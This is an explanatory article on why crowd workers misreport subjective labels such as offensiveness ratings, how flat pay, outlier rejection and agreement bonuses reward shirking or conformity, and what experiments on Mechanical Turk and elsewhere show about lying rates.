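# Misreporting of subjective labels by crowd workers, and payment schemes meant to make honesty pay

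## What a subjective label is and why it is hard to check

Crowd workers do small paid tasks online for a company or researcher, called the requester. Much of this work is labelling, in which a worker reads a comment, looks at an image or compares two texts, and picks an answer from a short list. Some answers record a fact about the item, while subjective labels record the worker's own impression or preference and have no agreed correct answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, notes that there are no public criteria for judging whether such an answer is truthful.

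Requesters collect subjective labels in large numbers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists sentiment, hate speech, humour, sarcasm, toxicity and emotion among the usual subjects. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) adds a task that has become central to AI development, choosing the better of two AI-written responses. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes, developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every response a score. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The fitting procedure cannot separate careless choices from considered ones, so it gives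 both the same weight.

### Three kinds of question

A worker might be asked whether a photograph of a wild cat shows an Iberian lynx. The question is hard, but it has a correct answer, even if the requester does not know it. Because a second worker would be judging the same fact, two independent answers of "yes" make "yes" more likely to be correct, and if the two workers disagree, one of them is wrong. A zoologist could determine the correct answer.

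Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, call a task subjective when it has several plausible labels and no single valid truth. Their leading example is an offensive comment. The sentence "I hate boomers" is clear, yet people differ on whether it counts as hate speech. They do not differ at random, though. If one reader takes offence, the comment probably contains something that would bother other readers too, so a second reader's opinion carries some information about the first's. But a second reader who feels nothing has not shown that the first was mistaken. More context resolves some of these disagreements. Khurana and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur reads differently once the reader knows who wrote it. However, no extra context will make everyone agree on whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech.

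How much raters agree varies a good deal from task to task. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion, and 0.46 for the hate-speech collection HateXplain.

In matters of personal taste, such as whether an abstract painting is pleasant to look at, one person's opinion reveals little or nothing about another's. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. Private taste made up 75% of taste in the artworks and 40% in the faces. Since a quarter of taste was shared even for abstract art, entirely private taste is best thought of as a limiting case.

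For a subjective label, asking the same person again is more informative than asking somebody else. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters judged each face twice. For gender, the correlation was 0.87 between a rater's two answers and 0.79 between different raters. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Raters held fairly stable views of dominance that others only partly shared. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* summarizes a study by Vessel and Rubin that found the same pattern in preferences between images. Individuals were consistent, but agreement between them was low, and it was lowest for abstract images.

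The wording of a task can change whether a requester can check the answer. Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separate descriptive annotation, which surveys what workers themselves believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief that the guidelines spell out. "Does this comment offend you?" is descriptive, while "Does this comment break rule 4?" is prescriptive, and a requester can mark the answer to it wrong. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a fully descriptive task. Annotators rated 1,000 texts on a hundred-point scale of subjectivity, and the instructions told them that no text had a single correct rating and that the requesters wanted several different assessments of each. Under those instructions, a requester has no grounds for calling a particular rating false.

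Comparisons of AI responses probably mix all three kinds. One response may contain a factual error, most readers may find it clearer, and some may like its tone. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement between annotators, the usual measure of quality, is not necessarily meaningful for preference tasks.

### The worker's position

Theorists call the impression a worker forms of an item the "signal" and the label the worker submits the "report". Only the worker sees the signal, and nothing obliges them to report it truthfully, so the two can differ. Misreporting means submitting a report that does not reflect one's signal, either by lying about it or by never forming one. Answering without doing the work needed to form a signal is called shirking.

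Forming a signal takes effort. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, model this effort as all or nothing, so a worker either makes the effort and receives a signal, or makes no effort and receives none. Reporting something false takes no extra effort. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that if the requester pays the same whatever the worker reports, making an effort is irrational if it is even slightly burdensome. Many people do honest work anyway, out of interest or conscience, but the pay gives them no reason to.

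Both models assume that workers care about their pay and effort and have no stake in how the requester uses the labels. This assumption is more plausible for someone tagging holiday photographs than for someone labelling political speech.

### A running example

Suppose a requester wants to know which comments on a forum are offensive. Half of the comments are plain, and no rater finds them offensive. The other half are contested, and each rater has a 40% chance of finding such a comment offensive, independently of the other raters. A rater sees the comment and forms the signal "offensive" or "fine", but does not learn which half it came from. All raters know these proportions in advance. (Economists call this a common prior: everyone holds the same beliefs about how signals are distributed before seeing an item.)

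An "offensive" signal can arise only on a contested comment, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. For two raters who read the same comment, the four possible pairs of signals have these probabilities:

| | Second rater: "offensive" | Second rater: "fine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: "offensive" | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| First rater: "fine" | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The top left entry is 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.08. The entry for "fine" twice is 0.68, with 0.5 from the plain comments and 0.18 (0.5 × 0.60 × 0.60) from the contested ones.

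A rater who sees a comment as "offensive" knows that it is contested, and so expects a random peer to see it as "offensive" with probability 0.40 (in the table, 0.08 / 0.20). A rater who sees it as "fine" cannot be sure whether it is contested, but the probability that it is drops from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.375. This rater therefore expects a peer to find it offensive with probability 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.15.

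Two features of these numbers matter for any attempt to pay for honesty. First, an offended rater still thinks there is a 0.60 chance that a peer was not offended. Second, being offended raises the rater's estimate of the chance that a peer was offended from 0.15 to 0.40. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, call this second property stochastic relevance, and their method of paying for honest ratings depends on it. If offence were purely a matter of taste, with every comment bothering a random fifth of readers, both estimates would be 0.20 and one rater's signal would contain no information about another's. Agreement in the example is also far from perfect, with a kappa of 0.25, close to the figure for GoEmotions.

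### Ways of misreporting

The easiest way to misreport is to answer without looking at the item. Slashdot, a news and commentary site, gave its users points for rating comments, and its staff noticed that some ratings came in faster than anyone could have read the comments. The staff called this "vote dumping", according to Miller and colleagues.

Other workers form their own judgement but report what they think the majority will say. Faltings (2023), in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, describes a passenger whose plane was eight hours late and whose baggage was lost, on an airline with an excellent reputation. If the reward depends on matching another passenger's rating, the passenger is better off submitting a good rating. Factual labels can be affected too. In an example of Lehmann's, a worker who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that others will writes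 only "lynx".

Some workers give the label they think the requester wants, which may be very different from the one most other workers would give. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, calls this "performative alignment". It describes workers in the Global South who suppress their own reading of an item and guess what the requester wants, because the requester may otherwise refuse to pay.

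A worker may also want to influence the result. Shnayder and colleagues mention a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more business, and Lehmann mentions a policy adviser with political beliefs. Rawat includes ideologically motivated labelers among the people who may be supplying preference data for language models. Such a worker benefits from lying even without being paid for it, so a payment for honesty has to outweigh that benefit.

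Last, a worker can paste the comment into a chatbot and submit its answer. This label depends on the comment, unlike one chosen without reading, so it looks like work, but it doesn't reflect the worker's own impression. Some requesters build a milder version of this into the task by showing workers a machine's suggested label and asking them to check it. Munir and colleagues conclude from the literature that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree.

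Misreporting is hard to detect from the labels alone, because an honest minority view and a careless answer can produce the same label on the same item. Suppose an honest rater would label a contested comment "offensive" 40% of the time, and a worker who flips a coin would do so 50% of the time. Seeing that label shifts the odds between the two by a factor of only 1.25, which is very weak evidence. A longer record helps somewhat. Someone who clicks "fine" on everything will produce twenty "fine" labels in a row, while an honest rater in the running example would do so only about 1% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20). But that figure assumes that every rater has the same chance of taking offence. A person who rarely takes offence could read all twenty comments, honestly mind none of them, and leave an identical record.

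The limited real data available point in the direction the arithmetic suggests. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of harmful language and an opinion survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work. In both datasets, the original researchers had marked the participants they judged to be spammers. Most of these spammers had answer patterns that looked like other participants', and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, whereas most detection methods expect random clicking. Filters that look for unusual labelling often removed people who merely disagreed. The evidence is thin because only these two of the 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered met their requirements, and the spam marks came from imperfect quality checks.

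### Equilibrium, incentive compatibility and scoring rules

If the requester cannot detect misreports from the labels, they can still try to make honesty the better-paid choice. Which choice pays better may depend on what the other workers do, so labelling is a game in the economist's sense. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each worker, such that no worker can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. In a truthful equilibrium, each worker does best by being honest if all the others are honest. In an uninformative equilibrium, the workers all choose their reports without regard to the items, and still no one gains by changing alone. For example, if pay depends on matching and everybody clicks "fine" without reading, a worker who starts to read and report honestly loses money.

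A payment scheme can make honesty an equilibrium without giving workers a financial reason to be honest. Miller and colleagues observe that when pay does not depend on the reports, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, including honesty, because nobody's report changes what they receive. They therefore look for a strict equilibrium, in which a worker who departs from honesty expects to earn less.

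A scheme is incentive-compatible if honest reporting maximizes a worker's expected pay, under stated assumptions about the other workers. In the strictest version, honesty is best whatever the others do. Schemes that compare workers with one another usually guarantee only that honesty is best if the others are honest. For this reason, Lehmann advises against such schemes wherever the requester can check reports against the truth.

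The standard tool for the checkable case is the proper scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasts under which stating one's true probabilities gives the highest expected pay. Let q(x) be the probability that the forecaster states for each possible outcome x, and let o be the outcome that occurs. The quadratic rule pays

score = 2q(o) − Σ q(x)²

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The first term rewards a high stated probability on what happened. The second is a charge for concentrating probability on few outcomes, and without it a forecaster would do best to put everything on the likeliest one. To see that the two terms balance exactly, let p(x) be what the forecaster really believes. The expected score is then 2Σ p(x)q(x) − Σ q(x)², which rearranges to

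expected score = Σ p(x)² − Σ (p(x) − q(x))²

The forecaster can't change the first sum. The second is the squared distance between what the forecaster believes and what they report, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

If the offended rater in the running example is scored like the forecaster and believes there is a 40% chance that the next rater will also see "offensive", stating 40% earns 0.52 on average. Rounding down to zero earns 1 if the next rater sees "fine" and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.20. As Miller and colleagues note, a requester can multiply all the scores by a positive number or add a fixed sum to them without changing the incentive, which makes it possible to avoid negative pay and compensate workers for their effort. The argument assumes that workers care only about their average earnings, not about risk.

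It also assumes that the outcome will eventually be known. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained, but no later event shows whether a comment offended the worker who said it did. Peer prediction schemes instead score a worker's label against other workers' labels, which may also be misreported.

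## How ordinary pay rules reward misreporting

Requesters usually pay for labels using rules much simpler than a scoring rule. They pay a fixed price per item, and may withhold it for labels that look odd or add a bonus for labels that match other workers' labels. Using the running example, we can calculate what a rater would earn under each rule by answering honestly and by answering some other way.

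### Flat pay

A flat fee per task gives a rater no reason to lie, but it rewards skipping the reading. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a labeller in Colombia, Oskarina Fuentes, who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. At 5 cents a comment, an honest rater who takes 15 seconds to read and judge each one would get through 240 an hour and earn $12. A rater who clicks "fine" every two seconds would get through 1,800 and earn $90, as long as the comments last and nobody checks.

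Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed, but workers earn as much for idling as for reading. Employers therefore tend to set time limits, which bring back some of the pressure to rush.

### Rejecting outliers

A requester who suspects blind clicking may refuse to pay for labels that stand out. Suppose five workers label each comment "offensive" or "fine", and the requester rejects any label that none of the other four gave. One rater finds a comment offensive but knows that opinion is divided, and that each of the others, if honest, has a 60% chance of answering "fine". If the rater answers "offensive", the label is rejected if all four others answer "fine", which has probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If the rater answers "fine" instead, the label is rejected only if all four others answer "offensive", which has probability 0.4⁴, or just under 3%, about a fifth of the risk of answering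 honestly.

Averaged over all comments, a worker who clicks "fine" on everything without reading also loses less pay to this rule than an honest rater does, about 1.3% compared with about 3.4%.

Some requesters instead drop workers who disagree with the majority too often across their whole record. In the running example, a large crowd's majority label is "fine" on almost every comment, because even the contested ones bother only 40% of raters. An average honest rater therefore disagrees with the majority on 20% of comments. An honest but more sensitive rater, who takes offence at 60% of contested comments, disagrees on 30%. A worker who flips a coin disagrees on 50%, and one who always clicks "fine" without reading never disagrees. A cutoff of 25% would remove the coin flipper and the sensitive rater but keep the worker who always clicks "fine". Lowering the cutoff to 10% would also remove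 the average honest rater.

### Paying for agreement

A requester can pay a bonus for common labels instead of punishing unusual ones. Comparing each label with a larger group makes honest raters with a minority view less likely to earn the bonus, because the majority of a large group depends less on luck. The table shows an offended rater's chance of earning the bonus if everyone else is honest.

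| Label must match | Chance if the rater reports "offensive" | Chance if the rater reports "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The majority of 3 others | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The majority of 5 others | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| The majority of 11 others | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The majority of 101 others | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With one other rater, honesty costs the offended rater 20 percentage points. With 101 others it costs almost the whole bonus.

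The rule in the top row, called output agreement, pays a worker for matching a single peer. It is the mildest of these rules, but an offended rater still does better by saying "fine". A rater who saw nothing wrong also does best with "fine", which matches an honest peer 85% of the time. When peers are honest, a worker therefore does best by always reporting "fine", which matches them on 80% of comments, compared with 76% for honest reporting.

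The other raters can work this out too. Once they all report "fine", agreement is 100%, and a rater who goes back to honest reporting matches the others only 80% of the time, so nobody has a reason to change or to read the comments. Agreement would also be 100% if they all reported "offensive". When everyone reports "fine", the requester never learns that 40% of raters object to the contested half. A requester who measures quality by agreement will even prefer these worthless labels to honest ones, which show 76% agreement.

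Agreement pay sometimes rewards honesty. Suppose contested comments bothered 70% of raters instead of 40%. An offended rater who said so would then match an honest peer 70% of the time, and a rater who saw nothing wrong would still do best with "fine" (a match 84% of the time). Honesty would be an equilibrium, although clicking "fine" on everything would remain one too. Honest raters earn the most only if their own impression is also the one a peer is most likely to have. Miller and colleagues rely on a weaker condition, stochastic relevance, which requires only that a rater's impression change the odds of a peer having each impression. Some later schemes adjust agreement pay for how common each label is, so the weaker condition can be enough.

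### The ESP game

Output agreement has one famous success, the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers see the same picture on the web and type words until both have typed the same one. They then score points and move on to the next picture, and they earn a large bonus if they agree on 15 pictures in two and a half minutes. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked players only to "think like each other", never to describe the picture. In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for nearly 294,000 pictures.

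The labels described the images well. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 of the images to 15 people who had not played the game, along with the first six words players had agreed on for each image. On average, these judges said they would use five of the six words to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they thought only 1.7% of the words had nothing to do with the image.

The game worked because the two strangers could choose any word, and the picture was all they shared to help them choose the same one. But when a question has only two possible answers, raters who know that most comments are fine can match each other by answering "fine" without reading the comments.

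Von Ahn and Dabbish foresaw that a large group of players might agree in advance to type "a" for every image. They paired players at random and proposed to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree. They could then replace live partners with recordings of earlier games, which "a" would not match. They also considered banning a word for the rest of a session once a pair had agreed on it. These defences suit open-ended labels much better than a yes-or-no question about offence. A worker who always clicks "fine" would match recordings of honest raters 80% of the time, still more often than an honest worker would, and banning "fine" would leave only one possible answer.

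Even in the game, players had a reason to hold back detail, like the worker in Lehmann's example who writes only "lynx". Von Ahn and Dabbish partly addressed this with "taboo words", which were words that earlier pairs had agreed on for an image and that later players could not use. As the general labels ran out, players had to try more specific ones.

### Waggoner and Chen's result

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, conclude that output agreement can draw out only common knowledge, which in game theory means something that both players know, that both know both know, and so on without end. If both players can always tell dogs from other animals, and both are aware of this, whether a picture shows a dog is common knowledge between them. But whether it shows a dachshund is not common knowledge if only one of them can recognise the breed.

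Output agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that common knowledge allows. Players who use only common knowledge always give the same answer, so a player who answers differently earns less.

In the running example, suppose two raters are both offended by a comment. Each knows that the comment is contested, but neither knows that the other knows, because neither can rule out that the other saw nothing wrong. Their only common knowledge about any particular comment is the set of proportions they knew before reading it, and given those proportions the most likely label is "fine".

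Asking for a number instead of a label doesn't help. Suppose the requester asks what share of readers would find the comment offensive, and pays a fixed sum minus the squared difference between two raters' answers. Each rater then maximizes expected pay by stating the average of what the partner might say. An offended rater's honest answer is 0.40 and an unoffended rater's is 0.15. But an offended rater who expects an honest answer from the partner should say 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.25, and an unoffended rater should similarly say about 0.19. If both raters expect these adjusted answers, their best answers move to about 0.21 and 0.20. Repeating this reasoning brings both answers to 0.20, the overall rate of offence, which everyone knew at the start. Waggoner and Chen prove that questions about averages always lead to the common-knowledge answer.

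When players must name the most likely option, the same kind of reasoning can lead to a worse result. In one of their examples, the right answer is a star with probability 0.40 and a triangle with probability 0.60, and two players earn a reward for agreeing. One player is an expert who always knows the answer. The other is a novice who recognises some of the triangles (probability 0.25) but cannot tell the rest (0.35) from stars. When unsure, the novice says "star", since 0.40 is more than 0.35. When the expert sees a triangle, there is a 58% chance (0.35 / 0.60) that the novice will call it a star, so the expert says "star" too. Since the expert now always says "star", the novice should say it even for a triangle they recognise. Both players end up saying "star" every time, including the quarter of cases in which both are certain that the answer is a triangle.

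Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment scheme without a way to check answers can guarantee a strict equilibrium that reveals more than common knowledge, unless it assumes something about how the players' information is related. Suppose a rater's only partner cannot see the comments. The partner's answers do not vary with the comment, so whichever label pays the rater best on an offensive comment also pays best on a harmless one. The result is about guarantees that hold for every possible group of workers, so honest equilibria can still exist in favourable cases, such as the one where 70% of raters take offence. Peer prediction schemes achieve more by assuming that workers' signals are related in particular ways.

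A third result, from Waggoner and Chen, is that a scheme has an uninformative equilibrium whenever the payments alone, with the items left out, form a game with a Nash equilibrium. Any game with finitely many players and answers has a Nash equilibrium, so uninformative equilibria are practically unavoidable in labelling work, though a scheme can make them pay badly.

### Raters who overestimate agreement

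All of this assumes that raters judge correctly how many people share their view. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate this, a bias called the false-consensus effect. Lehmann cites Carvalho and co-authors (2017), who argue that agreement pay can elicit honest answers from people with this bias because each expects to be in the majority.

In the running example, a modest bias would be enough to make an offended rater expect honesty to earn the bonus. The rater would have to believe that more than 50% of peers were also offended, when the true figure is 40%. If contested comments offended only 10% of raters, an offended rater would have to overestimate by more than 40 points, so the bias is least likely to help the smallest minorities. The rater must also expect offended peers to report honestly, and might stop expecting this after losing a few bonuses.

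The bias also gives raters little reason to read the comments. Suppose raters who are offended by a comment expect 55% of other raters to be offended too. By their estimate, answering honestly is 10 percentage points more likely to produce a match than answering "fine". But only 20% of comments offend them, so the average gain is 2 points. With a 5-cent bonus, reading a comment adds a tenth of a cent to their expected pay.

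### What data workers report

The rules above are simplified, and workers often don't know which one applies to them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. Of the survey respondents, 14% said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, 50% called them somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Both want better conditions for data workers, and they found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

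A Texas worker employed by the contractor GlobalLogic said the job required 97% accuracy and that the written guidance did not cover the range of AI responses to be rated. If accuracy meant agreement with the majority, an honest rater in the running example would score about 80%.

Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said that workers never learn why they have lost access, and that the platform says its silence keeps out scammers. The platform is partly right, since a worker who knows the cutoff also knows how much shirking is safe. But an honest worker who doesn't know how the requester will judge a label has good reason to choose the label least likely to cause trouble.

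Time limits can reduce hourly pay for workers who read carefully. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater for the contractor Telus said that a worker who spends ten minutes on a task estimated at five is paid for five. Two Telus raters gave their wage as $14 an hour, so that worker would effectively earn $7 an hour. More than 60% of workers escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short. If comments that raters disagree about take longer to judge, time limits will most reduce the quality of the labels for those comments.

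Workers can also lose more than the pay for one label. In the same survey, 31% of respondents said they had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described being suspended for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until a manager stepped in.

Accounts from other countries are similar, though less detailed. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes 137 interviews with European data workers. The lead researcher, Ter Hoeven, found that algorithms determine who gets a task and sometimes what it pays. About 8% of the workers depended entirely on data work as their main income, and they suffered most from poor conditions. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces and campaign for change, includes a Brazilian worker's video about strict time and quality management under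 opaque rules. It also includes Mophat Okinyi's report on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, which closed thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024. Higher pay may not bring security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even specialists who earn $150 an hour or more training AI models as expendable.

There is less direct evidence that raters change their judgments to fit a consensus. The closest comes from interviews that AWU-CWA and TechEquity held with former Outlier workers. One worker, who described themselves as a business specialist, said that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective" and that a non-specialist had marked down their work. Managers preferred not to handle the appeal and advised the worker to raise their average by completing more tasks. This shows a penalty for disagreeing with a reviewer, but the worker did not describe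 changing their judgments to avoid it.

Munir and colleagues go further and conclude that requesters manufacture consensus by refusing to pay for dissent. But their review gives no individual case of a changed rating, and the penalties it mentions are for departing from instructions, not for disagreeing with other raters. Such penalties may be fair when the task is to apply a written rule. Individual cases of changed ratings would be hard to document anyway, because a rater who gives the safe label leaves no rejected task or appeal.

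## How often crowd workers misreport

Researchers cannot count lies about subjective labels directly, because nobody else can observe whether a rater who reports "fine" was in fact offended. Most of what they know comes from lies about other things, such as the result of a coin toss or a recent flu vaccination. In those cases they know, or can estimate, how often an honest group would give each answer. They can then use the surplus of the best-paid answers to estimate how many people lied, but not to identify who did.

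### Coin flips on Mechanical Turk

Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to complete a survey. At the start, they asked the workers to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads, for a bonus of 10 cents per head. Nobody watched the flips, so a worker could collect the full $1 bonus by picking "10" from a menu. That dollar was worth about half an hour's work at the platform's median wage of about $2 an hour. The final sample had 1,366 workers, about half of whom were first asked to swear that they would answer truthfully.

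The 684 workers who saw no such request reported 6.33 heads on average, while honest reports would average 5. Ten heads in a row should happen about once in a thousand tries, but 122 of these workers (17.8%) claimed it. The rest reported 5.5 heads on average, so some of them lied too, but we can't tell how many from the average alone. About half of them lied if each liar added one head, or about one in six if each added three.

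Jacquemet and colleagues also recorded how long each worker spent on the question. They timed 28 students doing the task as fast as they could with coins already in hand, and the fastest took 27 seconds. They set the cutoff at 30 seconds, and 42.6% of the workers answered faster, taking 14 seconds on average. Few workers can have needed long to find a coin, since 91% of those in a separate survey said they had one within reach or could get one in half a minute. The true rate of shirking may be higher, because the test misses workers who didn't flip a coin but were slow for some other reason.

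The workers who answered too fast were three times as likely as the others to claim ten heads (29.1% compared with 9.4%). But most of them claimed fewer, and five was one of their two most common answers. Someone who makes up a plausible number like five to save time gives up the chance of a bigger bonus, but is still misreporting. About 48% of the reports almost certainly did not reflect ten real flips. These came from the 292 workers who answered too fast and the 37 or so slower workers who claimed ten heads.

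More than twice as many workers shirked as claimed ten heads, which would be odd if they cared only about money. Claiming ten heads paid 50 cents more than the average honest report. The slower workers spent 89 seconds on the question, so shirking saved about 75 seconds, worth 4 cents at $2 an hour. Many people seem to find it easier to skip a tedious step than to tell an obvious lie. If the same is true of labelling, raters who don't read the comments are a bigger problem than raters who read them and then lie, at least when no label pays better than another.

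Crowd workers do not seem to be unusually dishonest. *Honesty in an Online Labor Market* (Suri, Goldstein and Mason, 2011) found about as much dishonesty on Mechanical Turk as other researchers had found in laboratories.

### Asking workers to swear

The workers in the oath group had to say whether they swore upon their honour to answer the questions truthfully, and all but two swore. They could continue whatever they answered, and they did not yet know that they could earn more by lying.

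Among workers who swore to be truthful, 12.9% claimed ten heads, compared with 17.8% of those who took no oath, and the average claim was 6.06 heads rather than 6.33. Jacquemet and colleagues could not detect any effect among workers who claimed fewer than ten. The oath also hardly changed the share of workers who shirked by reporting coin flips they had not had time to make. That share was 40.0% with the oath and 42.6% without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

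Jacquemet and colleagues also asked the workers who had not sworn an oath at the start to swear that the number they had just reported was true, and told them that their answer would not affect the bonus. Sixty-nine workers, a tenth of the group, declined. Of those, 43 had claimed ten heads, so refusing was good evidence of misreporting. Agreeing was much weaker evidence of honesty, because the other 79 workers who had claimed ten heads all swore that it was true.

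In *Deterring cheating in online environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) tested honour codes on 2,378 Mechanical Turk workers and found that the codes had little effect on cheating. Honour codes cost a requester almost nothing, but they seem to prevent only some of the most blatant lies.

One result suggests that oaths might work better for questions about opinions than for the coin question. After the coin question, workers answered questions about themselves and their values, and their answers did not affect their pay. Those who had sworn an oath spent 243 seconds on this part, and the others spent 214. Jacquemet and colleagues tentatively suggest that workers thought the survey questions had consequences, but saw the coin as a slow way to produce a random number. They did not test whether the slower answers were more honest.

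### Lying to qualify

Requesters often want labels from particular people, such as members of a group that a slur targets, and usually have to rely on workers to describe themselves truthfully. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Mechanical Turk in which a substantial number of participants misrepresented their demographics, the products they owned or other characteristics to qualify. Some participants could read the requirement in the study itself, while others worked it out after being turned away or from experience with similar studies.

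Chandler and Paolacci warn that when a study recruits from a rare group, a large proportion of the responses can come from impostors, even if most workers are honest. Suppose 2% of workers belong to the group, and 10% of the rest would lie to take part. Out of 1,000 workers, 20 belong to the group and 98 pretend to, so 83% of those admitted are impostors. If the group made up half of all workers, 500 would belong and 50 would pretend to, so only 9% of those admitted would be impostors.

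Even a low rate of careless answers can make most uses of a rare label false. If a rater sees a threat of violence in 1% of comments and carelessly clicks "threat" on 2% of the rest, about two-thirds of the rater's "threat" labels are false.

*Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) measured how many people would lie to qualify for a study. Members of a national survey panel in the United States, who are not crowd workers, were invited to take a one-minute survey about vaccines, and 2,275 responded. The invitation stated the payment, but people learned the eligibility condition only when they opened the survey. The control group was open to anyone who had ever received a vaccine, whether or not they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and 52.2% said they had received a flu vaccine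 in that period. Three other groups could take part only if they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and three more only if they had not.

| Payment | Reported a flu vaccine when it was required | Reported a flu vaccine when it was disqualifying |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| $10 | 62.8% | 41.8% |
| $20 | 62.1% | 46.7% |

At $5, requiring the vaccine raised the share of people who reported having received it by 10.9 percentage points. Judging by the control group, 47.8% of people had not received the vaccine and needed to lie to qualify, so an estimated 22.8% of them lied (10.9 / 47.8). Across the six groups, these estimates range from 10.5% to 22.8%.

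Offering $20 instead of $5 did not increase lying. Perhaps the people willing to lie for $20 were also willing to lie for $5, and most of the others would not have lied for either sum. More people seem to have invented a vaccination than hidden one, but that difference may not be real, because the control group's vaccination rate has a margin of error of about six points. If the true rate was 55%, for example, the estimates at $5 would be 18% and 15% instead of 22.8% and 10.9%. The evidence that people lied at all is firmer, because the groups with opposite conditions differed by 15 to 21 points at every payment level, and that comparison does not depend on the control group.

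### Two syntheses of the research on lying

Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments of this kind, mostly outside crowd work. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 studies and concluded that people lie much less than their pay gives them reason to. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig extended that work to 565 experiments with 44,050 participants in *The Truth About Lies*, and estimated that about half of participants lied in three of the four designs.

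| Task | What participants could lie about | Estimated share who lied | Share of the possible exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Whether they got the winning side | 30% | 31% |
| Die roll | Which number they rolled | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix | How many number puzzles they solved | 48% | 17% |
| Sender–receiver | Which option would pay another player more | 51% | 51% |

The two conclusions are compatible because one is about how many people lie and the other is mainly about how much they gain by lying. In a typical die-roll experiment, a participant earns $1 for each point on the die. Honest reports would average $3.50, and the highest possible claim is $6. Participants claimed $4.24 on average, which is 30% of the way from the honest average to the maximum.

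Gerlach and colleagues estimated the number of liars from how few people reported a one. A fair die shows a one about 17% of the time. If only 8% of participants report it, about half of those who rolled a one must have claimed something better. This is probably an overestimate for participants as a whole, because people who roll a one have the most to gain from lying. So perhaps half of people lie about a die, but they leave 70% of the available money unclaimed. Jacquemet's workers exaggerated by a similar amount. Without the oath, they claimed 1.33 more heads than expected, which is 27% of the maximum possible excess of 5.

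The exact figures may be off, partly because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of this bias in almost all their measures, and correcting for it lowered the estimated share of liars in coin-flip experiments even further. Also, 77% of the experiments used students, and most studies comparing students with more representative groups have found students less honest. Crowd workers may differ from both groups. Gerlach and colleagues knew of only one comparison between online platforms, which found Mechanical Turk workers more dishonest than participants elsewhere. Many Mechanical Turk workers take surveys almost every day, so they may be quicker to notice that nobody can check their answers.

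In a later, harsher critique, *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, Bartoš collected 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that few would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Of the 61 articles with several results, 11 had results that were too consistent to be credible. Bartoš also cites the 2021 retraction of a paper by Shu and co-authors, which had reported that people are more honest when they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards.

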